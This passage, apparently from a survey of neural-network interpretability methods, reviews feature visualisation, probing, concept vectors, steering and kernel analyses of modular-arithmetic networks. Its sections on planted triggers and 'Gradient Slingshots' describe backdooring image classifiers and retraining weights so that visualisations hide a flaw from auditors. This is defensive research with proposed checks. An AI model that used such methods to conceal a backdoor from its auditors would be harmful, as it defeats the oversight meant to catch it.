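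Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. Each of five conditions had 50 participants, recruited online:

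| Images shown as a guide | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Natural, blurred or mixed | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible would have scored 63%. Synthetic images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs, even though the task was designed around the supposed advantage of synthetic images. The squares were all the same size and shape, so the test could not detect more precise understanding, such as knowing that a unit responds to the outline of an eye but not to its colour.

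*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) automates a similar test. It prompts a model to describe a sparse visual feature in one sentence, based on natural images with high and low activations and reconstructions in which the feature is weaker or stronger. A second prompt gives the description and asks which of two images activates the feature more. The reconstructions provide evidence about causes, as optimised images are meant to, but they start from a real image instead of noise.

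### Triggers planted in image classifiers

Natural photographs can only reveal features that appear in the analyst's dataset, so synthetic images might be more useful for finding flaws triggered by features outside it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested this by planting 12 flaws in a ResNet-50 classifier, each linking a trigger to a wrong class. Four triggers were small patches pasted into the image, such as a smiley face that made the network output "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network output "cicada" 31% of the time.

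The researchers used nine methods to synthesise or select images for each affected class, and kept the ten best from each method. Ten groups of 100 people, one for each method and one for all nine together, tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, people were right 49% of the time, and no method worked for the style triggers. Two of the best methods used an image generator to create patches that fool the classifier.

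The results of activation maximisation depended heavily on how the image was represented. Images optimised for a class score in Fourier space gave no convincing evidence of success, but images optimised for the same score were among the most useful when a small network generated each pixel's colour from its position. Visualising the class score also worked better than visualising ten inner neurons that strongly affected the class, probably because a trigger involves many neurons and each neuron also responds to other things.

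The test was easier than a real search for flaws, because the researchers already knew which classes to visualise and the participants chose from a short list. Planted triggers also tend to be unusually strong associations.

A follow-up competition included four secret triggers, all ordinary objects, and gave entrants the affected classes but not the short list. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun et al., 2024) reports that two of the five entries identified all four. One used a fine-tuned image generator, which also set a new record on the original triggers. The other, which synthesised no images, converted words into directions in the classifier's activation space and used gradients to measure how sensitive each class was to them. It found the triggers by looking for words that the altered classifier was sensitive to but a normal one was not.

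An entry based on activation maximisation with very weak constraints identified three of the four triggers and guessed "Christmas tree" for the fourth, a potted plant. Its designers had found that maximising the raw class score tended to hide triggers behind the class's ordinary features, so they used a measure of the activation's direction instead of its size. Ordinary features still dominated many images, and style triggers remained hard to find.

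### Visualisations that do not match normal behaviour

A unit's visualisation can also be unrelated to how the unit responds to real images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by adding a small circuit to Inception V1. The circuit detected whether an input was a photograph or a synthetic image, and replaced the unit's normal response with an unrelated one if the input was synthetic. With such circuits throughout the last layer, the researchers could make the visualisations show arbitrary patterns, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

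In ResNet-50, they made all 512 units in one layer produce nearly identical visualisations without changing accuracy. This version worked because optimised images activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so the added components could stay inactive on all real data.

An inspector could notice such extra components, but *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2025) showed that retraining the existing weights can produce the same deception without them. The retraining changed the network's response to the kinds of synthetic input that ascent passes through, while keeping activations on real images close to their original values. In one case, the visualisation of a ResNet-50 unit for wolf spiders took on the fur and eyes of a Dalmatian, and overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. In another, a weapon detector had a planted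 flaw that made it treat assault rifles as harmless. The visualisation of its rifle feature became a penguin, although the feature still recognised rifles perfectly, so an auditor who relied on the picture would have missed the flaw.

The four-pixel unit shows why this is possible. Changing its weights from (3, −1, 3, −1) to (−1, 3, −1, 3) doesn't change its response to uniform patches, but it reverses the stripes in the image that ascent produces. Accuracy tests use only realistic images. Ascent starts from noise and passes through inputs that these tests don't cover, so someone can change the network's response to those inputs with little effect on its measured accuracy.

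Ordinary networks may have a milder form of the problem. Geirhos and colleagues visualised each class score in an unaltered Inception V1, then compared the activations the visualisations produced at every layer with those produced by photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that 1 is typical of two photographs of the same class and 0 of two photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and similarity rose only in the last third. The network therefore computed the class scores for visualisations largely differently from how it computed them for photographs. The researchers tested one network and one visualisation method, and propose the comparison as a check for new methods.

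They also proved that a unit's highest and lowest points reveal little about its other responses. For example, let x and y lie between 0 and 1. The functions 0.9x + 0.1y and 0.1x + 0.9y both have a maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so activation maximisation and minimisation give the same results for both. However, their values at (1, 0) are 0.9 and 0.1. Their gradients, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), distinguish them. For neural networks in general, no method that uses only the two extreme inputs and their values can guarantee better predictions than always guessing the midpoint. This is a worst-case result, and the 82% accuracy in the first human study shows that the images can still be informative in practice.

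As a remedy, Bareeva and colleagues propose checking which natural images activate the unit most. The manipulation has to preserve responses to real data, so the top images should stay largely the same. For the rifle feature, about 91 of the top 100 images were the same before and after, and none showed a penguin. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 were the same, although a Dalmatian appeared in first place.

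This check requires a dataset that contains the feature, so it may miss a trigger that the analyst has no pictures of. Other researchers have shown that retraining can change which natural images rank highest. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining visualisations with natural examples and other methods.

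## Probing with labelled examples

Activation maximisation can only illustrate a direction that the analyst already has. A probe supplies one for any property that somebody can label:

1. Choose a property, such as "the photograph shows a horse", and collect inputs with and without it.
2. Split the inputs into a training set and a test set.
3. Run them through the network, with its weights fixed, and store the activation z at one layer.
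4. On the training set, fit a vector v and a constant b so that v·z + b is positive when the property is present and negative when it is absent. Logistic regression, a common choice, turns this number into a probability with a sigmoid and adjusts v and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible.
5. Measure accuracy on the test set, then on shifted data that break the property's usual associations, such as horses on beaches instead of in fields.

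Dividing v by its length gives a direction, which researchers often call a concept activation vector.

The test set matters because an activation usually has far more entries than there are labelled examples. *Probing the Probes* fitted probes for 148 kinds of object at a late layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it for each probe. Every probe classified its training images perfectly, but average test accuracy was 81%. Many directions can separate so few examples, and the optimiser partly determines which one the analyst gets. A simpler method, difference-in-means, takes the average activation over examples with the property and subtracts the average over examples without it.

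High test accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property in a form the probe can extract. But a flexible enough probe with enough data could detect a horse from the raw pixels of a photograph, or from any layer that preserves the information in them, so the network itself may have computed nothing that helps to recognise horses. High accuracy also doesn't show that later layers use the information, as with the sum i + j in the toy network.

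### Control tasks and untrained networks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They gave each word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always count as a verb. They then trained the same kind of probe on these labels, which it could learn only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

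Their figures are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned the random labels with 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second had higher selectivity, at 31.4. One explanation is that words are easier to tell apart in the first layer, which helps a probe memorise their random labels.

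Barez and colleagues treat low selectivity as inconclusive, since it doesn't show that the property is missing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the measure because activations usually reveal which word the model is reading, so success on the random labels partly reflects the activations and not only the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or many parameters scores worse on this measure, even if it ends up accurate.

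A good control preserves the shortcut that the analyst suspects a probe of using. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles labels only among activations from the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. All 50 probes in the main results scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

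Comparing the trained network with an untrained one shows how much training contributed. Random weights preserve a good deal of the input, so a probe on an untrained network often beats chance. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) made this comparison for nine image classifiers, using probes that reconstruct a layer's input instead of predicting a label. The difference between trained and random layers varied with the architecture. Researchers disagree about whether probes should be simple or as powerful as possible, but here the linear probe and the largest nonlinear one agreed on which layer did better in 18 of 20 cases.

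### Removing the information

Neither control tests whether the network uses the property. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by deleting a property's directions until no new linear classifier could do better than guessing the most common label. Deleting many directions damages the network regardless of what they contain, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

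Their results on BERT, also now historical, include a clear case of information that was present but not needed. A probe on the final activations detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Deleting this information left BERT's word prediction accuracy at 94%. Deleting information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered it to 62%, while deleting random directions lowered it only to 90%. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

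The result depends on how precisely the method deletes the property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments and compared the original method with mean projection. This deletes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% before any deletion:

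| Property deleted | Method | Directions | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy with random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | Original | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical relation | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine part of speech | Original | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Fine part of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Coarse part of speech | Original | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
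| Coarse part of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For the first two properties, the original method did less damage than random deletion, so it gave no evidence that BERT used them. Mean projection gave evidence that BERT used all three, and after the deletion a new probe could recover little or none of the deleted property. Mean projection also suggested a smaller role for coarse parts of speech than the original method did, with a drop of 7 points instead of 21. LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property, led to the same conclusions.

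Many researchers delete only the direction that the probe found, but *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why this is not enough. Suppose an activation stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly. If the model uses the first copy, its performance collapses even though the information is still there. If it uses the second, its performance doesn't change, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use y. The gradient of the model's output would show which copy the model uses.

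Small networks trained to track nested brackets or the parity of a string of bits behaved similarly. After Jiang deleted a probe's direction, a new probe on the same layer was as accurate as the first in every case tested. On the bracket task, the deletion still lowered a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third. Deleting directions until no linear probe worked removed 71% and 89% of two pretrained models' accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions removed under 3%. In the pretrained models, the probe worked best several layers after the layer where deletion did the most damage, so probe accuracy is a poor guide to where a model uses a property. These methods delete only what a linear probe can detect, so a nonlinear trace of the property may survive.

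### Othello and the choice of labels

A linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a simple form if the analyst picks the wrong labels. The best-known case involves Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs, and trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes an eight-layer transformer trained to predict legal moves. Its training data contained only lists of moves from 20 million random games, without the board or the rules. The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

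Li and colleagues then probed for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. They concluded that the transformer had learned a nonlinear representation of the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. They marked each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"):

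| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Simple algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then m × t, with 1 for black and −1 for white. If the network stores m and t along separate directions, a linear probe can read either but not their product, just as the earlier linear probe failed on x₁². On average, about 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 76%, close to the observed 75%.

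The new labels make sense for the transformer, which has to predict moves for both players with the same weights. But someone had to think of them, and the low score for black and white didn't indicate what they should be. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) confirmed the result and found that the linear probe worked even on a one-layer transformer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and also found evidence that they learn the board.

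The comparison with an untrained network was weaker in the second study. Nanda and colleagues report that probes on the untrained network were only 34% to 37% accurate, although always guessing the most common state of each square at each move is 62% accurate. A well-fitted probe should have done at least that well.

Their intervention provides better evidence. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 test positions, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which adjusts activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe gives the desired reading, left an average of 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average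 from 2.73 to 0.02.

The transformer therefore uses these directions, but perhaps not for every prediction. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also has simpler rules for nearly full boards. Changing the board directions still worked in these late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors.

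### Directions that include the background

A probe can also be accurate because it detects something that usually accompanies the property. *Probing the Probes* demonstrated this by training a second probe for each concept. For "horse", the second probe was trained only on images without horses, to distinguish those that the first probe had mistaken for horses from others. Across all 148 concepts, the second probes recognised the original concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first probes. The directions of the two probes for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

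Some of this agreement is built in, because the researchers chose the second probe's training images for their high scores along the first probe's direction. Three new measures test more directly whether a direction matches its concept:

- Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after random backgrounds have replaced the originals.
- The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for the concept that comes from inside the object's outline.
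- Augmentation robustness measures how little the reading along the direction changes, relative to the whole activation, when the image is flipped, turned grey, made noisy or given a new background.

The researchers also tried probes trained to match the object's outline, and versions of each probe that use the same weights at every position in the image:

| Probe | Ordinary accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
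|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference-in-means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Outline | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Logistic regression, same weights everywhere | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Outline, same weights everywhere | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

When the background changed, the ordinary probes lost most of their accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the drop may be because pasting an object onto a random background produces an unnatural image. The outline probes lost less, but they need a hand-drawn outline for every training image. Every probe had a robustness score above 0.9, but these scores are hard to interpret on their own because even a random direction would score close to 1 in a space with so many dimensions.

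More training images helped logistic regression but not difference-in-means. If 99 of 100 horse photographs show grass, the one without grass barely changes the average that difference-in-means uses, while logistic regression can adjust to that photograph.

These errors carry over to any later use of the direction. Concept activation vectors were designed for a gradient-based test. The analyst computes how fast a class score changes for each image as the activation moves along the concept's direction, then reports how often the change is positive across images. In ResNet-50, moving towards "dog" raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. This shows that the network is sensitive to the direction. But if a "horse" direction includes grass, the analyst will wrongly attribute the effect of grass to horses.

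### Concept vectors from recursive feature machines

In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) obtain concept vectors from recursive feature machines, which alternate between fitting a kernel regression and computing the average gradient outer product (AGOP) of the fitted predictor. They label prompts by whether a concept is present, train a machine at each layer to predict the labels from the language model's activations, and take the top eigenvector of its AGOP as the concept vector.

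The method uses an AGOP but is still supervised probing, because it takes the gradients of a predictor fitted to the labels, not those of the language model. Suppose an activation has two entries, the label depends only on the first, and the language model's output depends only on the second. The AGOP of the fitted predictor gives (1, 0), while the AGOP of the language model's output gives (0, 1). The concept vector shows where the label can be read, but an intervention is needed to test whether the language model uses it.

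The predictor has an advantage over a linear probe because it can be nonlinear. If it learned the product m × t from black and white labels in Othello, its AGOP would cover the directions of both m and t, though a single eigenvector could still be any mixture of the two.

In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the gain in detecting concepts was modest. Using the best single layer, the three methods classified hallucinated text, or prompts likely to cause it, with these accuracies:

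| Benchmark | Recursive feature machine | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 91.6% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| HaluEval, general | 82.0% | 78.6% | 71.0% |
| FAVA | 63.9% | 62.6% | 57.8% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2% | 68.6% | 67.9% |

The last two test sets are small, and their results varied by 3 to 6 points between random splits. Combining all the layers narrowed some of the gaps. On HaluEval, for example, the machines then reached 93.8% and logistic regression 93.5%.

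Beaglehole and colleagues found that the machines' vectors were best at steering a model to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript. All the methods did about equally well at changing the human language of a reply.

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, ran a larger comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. They steered it towards 512 concepts, such as moods, fears and fields of expertise, and another model judged its replies. The machines' vectors succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.4% for difference-in-means, 73.8% for PCA on differences between activations, 69.7% for logistic regression and 50.8% for linear regression. The choice of token mattered more than the choice among the leading methods. The machines' success rate was 61.3% with activations from one fixed token near the end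 of the prompt, and 26.6% with activations from the next token. The scores count the best result over several steering strengths, which raises them for every method.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, found no such advantage when they used a single strength for each task. They steered four models on 11 tasks, including step-by-step reasoning and translation. They also tested a version that learns to set the strength separately for each layer and token. The average accuracies were:

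| Strength | Concept vector | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Recursive feature machine | 51.3% | 65.1% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Fixed | Logistic regression | 55.1% | 66.3% | 74.3% | 76.3% |
| Fixed | Difference-in-means | 46.8% | 69.0% | 75.9% | 74.6% |
| Learned | Recursive feature machine | 58.9% | 86.5% | 83.6% | 88.0% |
| Learned | Logistic regression | 58.9% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 83.6% |
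| Learned | Difference-in-means | 58.6% | 82.2% | 77.5% | 87.2% |

The vectors from recursive feature machines were best or tied for best on every model when their strengths were learned, but never the best at a fixed strength. Radhakrishnan, who helped develop the machines, co-wrote all three studies, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Random directions did surprisingly well in the same experiments. Steering Qwen2.5-7B along a random direction gave an average accuracy of 72.4% with learned strengths and 32.0% with a fixed strength. When the strength can vary with the context, successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents the concept. Hsu and colleagues also used single directions to detect the 11 concepts. Averaged over layers, the machines' directions were 93% to 97% accurate and random ones 66% to 68%. At the best layer for each concept, however,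 random directions reached 85% to 96%, so a high score at a hand-picked layer is weak evidence unless random directions are tested in the same way.

The best direction for detecting a concept may also differ from the best one for steering. Suppose the activations in two classes have distributions of the same shape, with a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, and their means differ by (10, 1). The best linear classifier relies almost entirely on the second axis, where the classes barely overlap. But to turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other, the analyst has to add (10, 1), which is 84 degrees away from the classifier's direction. Difference-in-means gives exactly this vector. Beaglehole and colleagues consider it an open question why directions that detect a concept so often steer it too.

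## Tests on small networks whose solution is known

To measure how far a recovered direction is from the one a network uses, researchers need a network whose solution they know independently. Most such networks have learned either to do modular arithmetic or to track a hidden random process.

### Scoring a recovered subspace

Individual eigenvectors are arbitrary when their eigenvalues are equal, so many tests compare whole subspaces. Suppose a method returns k perpendicular directions and the known features span m dimensions. The subspace overlap is the sum of the squared inner products between each returned direction and each vector in an orthonormal basis of the known subspace. The choice of basis doesn't affect the overlap, and its maximum is the smaller of k and m.

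Random directions also score above zero. In a space of N dimensions, the squared entries of a random unit vector sum to 1, so each averages 1/N. The vector's squared projection onto an m-dimensional subspace therefore averages m/N, and k random directions score km/N on average. For patterns over examples, such as the eigenvectors of an empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK), N is the number of examples. With 841 examples and a 28-dimensional subspace, 56 random directions score about 1.9, while 420 score about 14. An overlap of 14 out of 28 is therefore far above chance for 56 directions but no better than chance for 420.

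Beating random directions is a low bar, and three further controls rule out more specific explanations:

- PCA on the same data shows whether the gradients added anything.
- The same network before training shows how much of the structure comes from the inputs and the architecture.
- Several random seeds show whether the result depends on one favourable run, since networks trained on the same task can learn different features.

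The untrained network is an important control because random weights can give good scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For 100 directions from each autoencoder, another language model explained what activated the direction, then used its explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages also activated it.

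The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more in the smallest ones. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input embedding with fresh noise, so that a word no longer had a consistent vector. The scores therefore depended more on regularities in the text than on what the model had learned. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already consists of sparse features and that random layers preserve or even sharpen this structure. They found some support for both ideas in toy models.

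A different measurement did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. Each direction in the random models tended to respond to only one or a few distinct tokens, at every depth, while the later layers of the trained models had directions that responded to a wider range.

### Modular addition and its Fourier solution

Modular addition is addition on a clock face with p hours. With p = 29, the sum of 20 and 15 is 6, because 35 is 6 more than 29. The network receives each number as a list of 29 entries, with a 1 in the position of that number and zeros elsewhere, and has one output for each possible answer. It trains on only some of the 29 × 29 = 841 pairs of numbers.

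These networks often show grokking, a delay between fitting the training examples and generalising. Accuracy on the training pairs reaches 100% while accuracy on the other pairs stays near zero and rises quickly only much later.

Lin tested the eNTK on a network with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons that square their inputs. Gromov had worked out the solution that such networks learn in 2023. Each neuron has a frequency k, from 1 to 14, and adds a wave in the first number, a, to a wave in the second number, b:

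cos(2πka/29 + φ₁) + cos(2πkb/29 + φ₂)

Squaring this sum produces, among other terms, twice the product of the two cosines. The identity 2 cos u cos v = cos(u + v) + cos(u − v) turns that product into a wave in a + b and a wave in a − b. The output weights have phases that make the waves in a + b reinforce each other, while most other terms cancel across the neurons. The score for a candidate answer q is then proportional to

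cos(2π(a + b − q)/29) + cos(4π(a + b − q)/29) + … + cos(28π(a + b − q)/29).

The total is 14 for the correct answer, because all 14 terms equal 1, and −0.5 for any other answer. For 20 + 15, the output for 6 scores 14 and the other 28 outputs score −0.5 each.

The known features are therefore four families of waves, in a, b, a + b and a − b. Each family has 28 features, a cosine and a sine at each of 14 frequencies. The waves in a − b are a by-product of squaring and don't help with the answer.

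Nanda, Chan and others showed in 2023 that transformers trained on modular addition use a similar algorithm with only a few "key frequencies", which differ between training runs. With fewer frequencies, the correct answer still gets the highest score, but by a smaller margin.

### The eNTK on modular addition

The eigenvalues of Lin's kernel formed two blocks of 56, each ending in a sharp drop. The first block matched the waves in a and b, and the second matched the waves in a + b and a − b. The maximum overlap with a single family is 28, and the first block had an overlap of 27.54 and the second 26.53. The random control had an overlap of about 1.8, close to the expected 56 × 28/841 = 1.86.

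However, the first block already existed before training. The kernel for the first layer's weights includes the inner product of the two input pairs, which is 2 if they are identical, 1 if they share one number in the same position, and 0 otherwise. For example, it is 1 for (3, 5) and (3, 8), and 0 for (3, 5) and (4, 8).

Even with no network involved, the table of these inner products has an eigenvalue of 29 for every function of a alone, or of b alone, that averages to zero. There are 28 independent functions of each kind, or 56 in total, so PCA on the raw inputs would find the same block. The waves in a at all 14 frequencies can together reproduce any function of a that averages to zero, so the high overlap shows only that the block separates examples by the values of a and b, not that the network uses waves.

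Only the second block tracks learning. It appeared around epoch 90 of 500, when accuracy on the held-out pairs rose. Its waves in a + b show that the network groups examples by their sum, which we would expect of any network that has learned the task. The waves in a − b are more informative. The correct answer doesn't depend on the difference, so these waves reflect how this network computes the sum.

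Lin also found two blocks of the expected size in networks trained with p = 19, 23 and 31. At p = 29, the eigenvalues changed abruptly at the transition while the eigenvectors changed smoothly, so the changes that prepared the network to generalise were more gradual than the change in its accuracy.

### The transformer results and other seeds

Lin also trained a one-layer transformer and computed a separate kernel for each of several weight matrices. In the main run the transformer used two key frequencies, so each family had four features. The top five eigenvectors of the unembedding matrix's kernel had an overlap of 3.97 out of 4 with the waves in a + b. This overlap rose smoothly during training and rose fastest around the onset of grokking.

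Four other seeds gave weaker results. The table shows the overlap with the waves in a + b for the leading eigenvectors of the unembedding matrix, and for the second group of eigenvectors of the matrix that leads out of the transformer's hidden layer of neurons:

| Run | Test accuracy | Unembedding matrix | Matrix leading out of the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | not listed | 3.97 of 4 | 3.94 of 4 |
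| Seed 1 | 96.9% | 6.41 of 8 | 4.35 of 8 |
| Seed 2 | 67.0% | 4.36 of 8 | 3.43 of 8 |
| Seed 3 | 100% | 3.94 of 4 | 2.70 of 4 |
| Seed 4 | 91.9% | 4.26 of 6 | 2.30 of 6 |

Random vectors scored below 0.3 in every case, so all the overlaps are well above chance. Lin considers the pattern robust, but the main run was cleaner than the others, and the unembedding matrix matched the waves least well in the network that had generalised least. Lin stopped every run after 4,000 epochs, so some networks may not have finished learning.

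The results in the table also give no evidence that gradients find more than PCA, because both matrices have the same eigenvectors as PCA without mean subtraction. The same is true of the second layer of the network with squaring neurons.

The kernels for earlier matrices in the transformer depend on gradients that can vary between examples. In the four extra runs, the leading eigenvectors of these kernels reached 63% to 96% of the maximum overlap with the waves in the separate inputs. This result is more informative than the one for the first block in the simpler network, because the comparison used only the key frequencies each transformer had learned.

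An earlier version of Lin's paper included a test in which the eNTK can return more directions than PCA. It used the toy models of superposition from Elhage and colleagues, with 50 features stored in 10 or 40 dimensions. PCA on the stored activations can return at most one direction per dimension, so at most 10 or 40 here, while the kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply after the 50th in every case Lin tried. When Lin weighted the outputs by the features' full importance, as in training, the leading eigenvectors matched the most important features. As Lin weakened this weighting, they matched less important features too, until they matched all 50 almost one to one. The task was favourable because each feature already had its own output.

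Researchers who decomposed the training history of a modular-addition transformer had less success. They stacked 400 snapshots of its weights and computed the singular vectors, of which only about five had large singular values. One seemed to hold memorised answers, and subtracting it improved generalisation. The others were sparse when written as sums of waves but were hard to interpret, even though the researchers already knew the network's algorithm in detail. They doubted that plain singular value decomposition or PCA would help much to find interpretable components. Their test was harder than an overlap score, because they tried to work out what each component meant and not only whether a group of components spanned the right subspace.

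### Kernel machines that learn modular arithmetic

Recursive feature machines can also learn modular arithmetic, although they have no neurons and don't use gradient descent. They repeatedly refit a kernel regression using its own average gradient outer product (AGOP). *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) trained them on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61.

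For about the first eight rounds, accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero and the test error barely moved. Accuracy then rose sharply to 100%. The training error was zero throughout, so it could not be used to predict this rise.

The AGOP changed much more steadily. It has 122 rows and columns, one for each possible value of a and one for each possible value of b. The informative part is the block that links the values of a to the values of b. By the end of training, this block was close to circulant. In a circulant block, the entries along each diagonal are equal, with the diagonals wrapping around at the edges, so the entry for (5, 3) equals the entry for (6, 4) because both pairs have the same difference. In a related pattern, entries are equal when the pairs have the same sum. Multiplying a wave by a matrix with either pattern gives another wave of the same frequency, which connects the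 AGOP to the Fourier solution.

Mallinar and colleagues measured how much the entries varied along each diagonal. This variation fell almost linearly during the first ten rounds, while the test error showed little improvement. An analyst can only use this measure after working out what pattern to look for. A second measure, the similarity between the current AGOP and the final one, can be used without knowing the pattern, but it requires a fully trained model.

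For multiplication and division, the AGOP showed no obvious pattern at first. The researchers then reordered its rows and columns by discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. With p = 5, for example, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so these numbers have the logarithms 0, 1, 2 and 3. The product of 2 and 4 is 3, and their logarithms add up to the logarithm of 3. After reordering, the diagonal stripes appeared. The method had found the structure without any prior information about it, but seeing it required some number theory.

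Two experiments tested whether this structure helps with learning. Ordinary kernel machines given inputs transformed by a random circulant pattern generalised better than the machines that had to learn the pattern. When trained on 17.5% of the pairs, neural networks given transformed inputs reached 100% accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks given the original inputs had not done so after 3,000. Any typical circulant pattern seems to be enough, so the particular one that a machine learns may be partly accidental.

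The first-layer weights of ordinary networks trained on the four tasks showed the same pattern. The correlation between the weight Gram matrix and the square root of the AGOP ranged from 0.924 for multiplication to 0.955 for addition. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the same weights appear in both matrices.

Mallinar and colleagues also proved that a kernel machine with suitable circulant matrices carries out the Fourier algorithm for subtraction exactly. They chose the matrices by hand, with a different one for each output, and assumed that the training set contains every possible pair. The theorem doesn't show that training would arrive at these matrices, although *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes it as a proof that recursive feature machines learn the algorithm.

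The useful matrix here is not low-rank, unlike in multi-index models, so keeping only a few eigenvectors could discard much of the solution.

### Belief states in hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model is a random process whose state is not observed directly. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. To predict the tokens as well as possible, an observer must track how likely each hidden state is, given the tokens so far. These probabilities are the observer's belief state.

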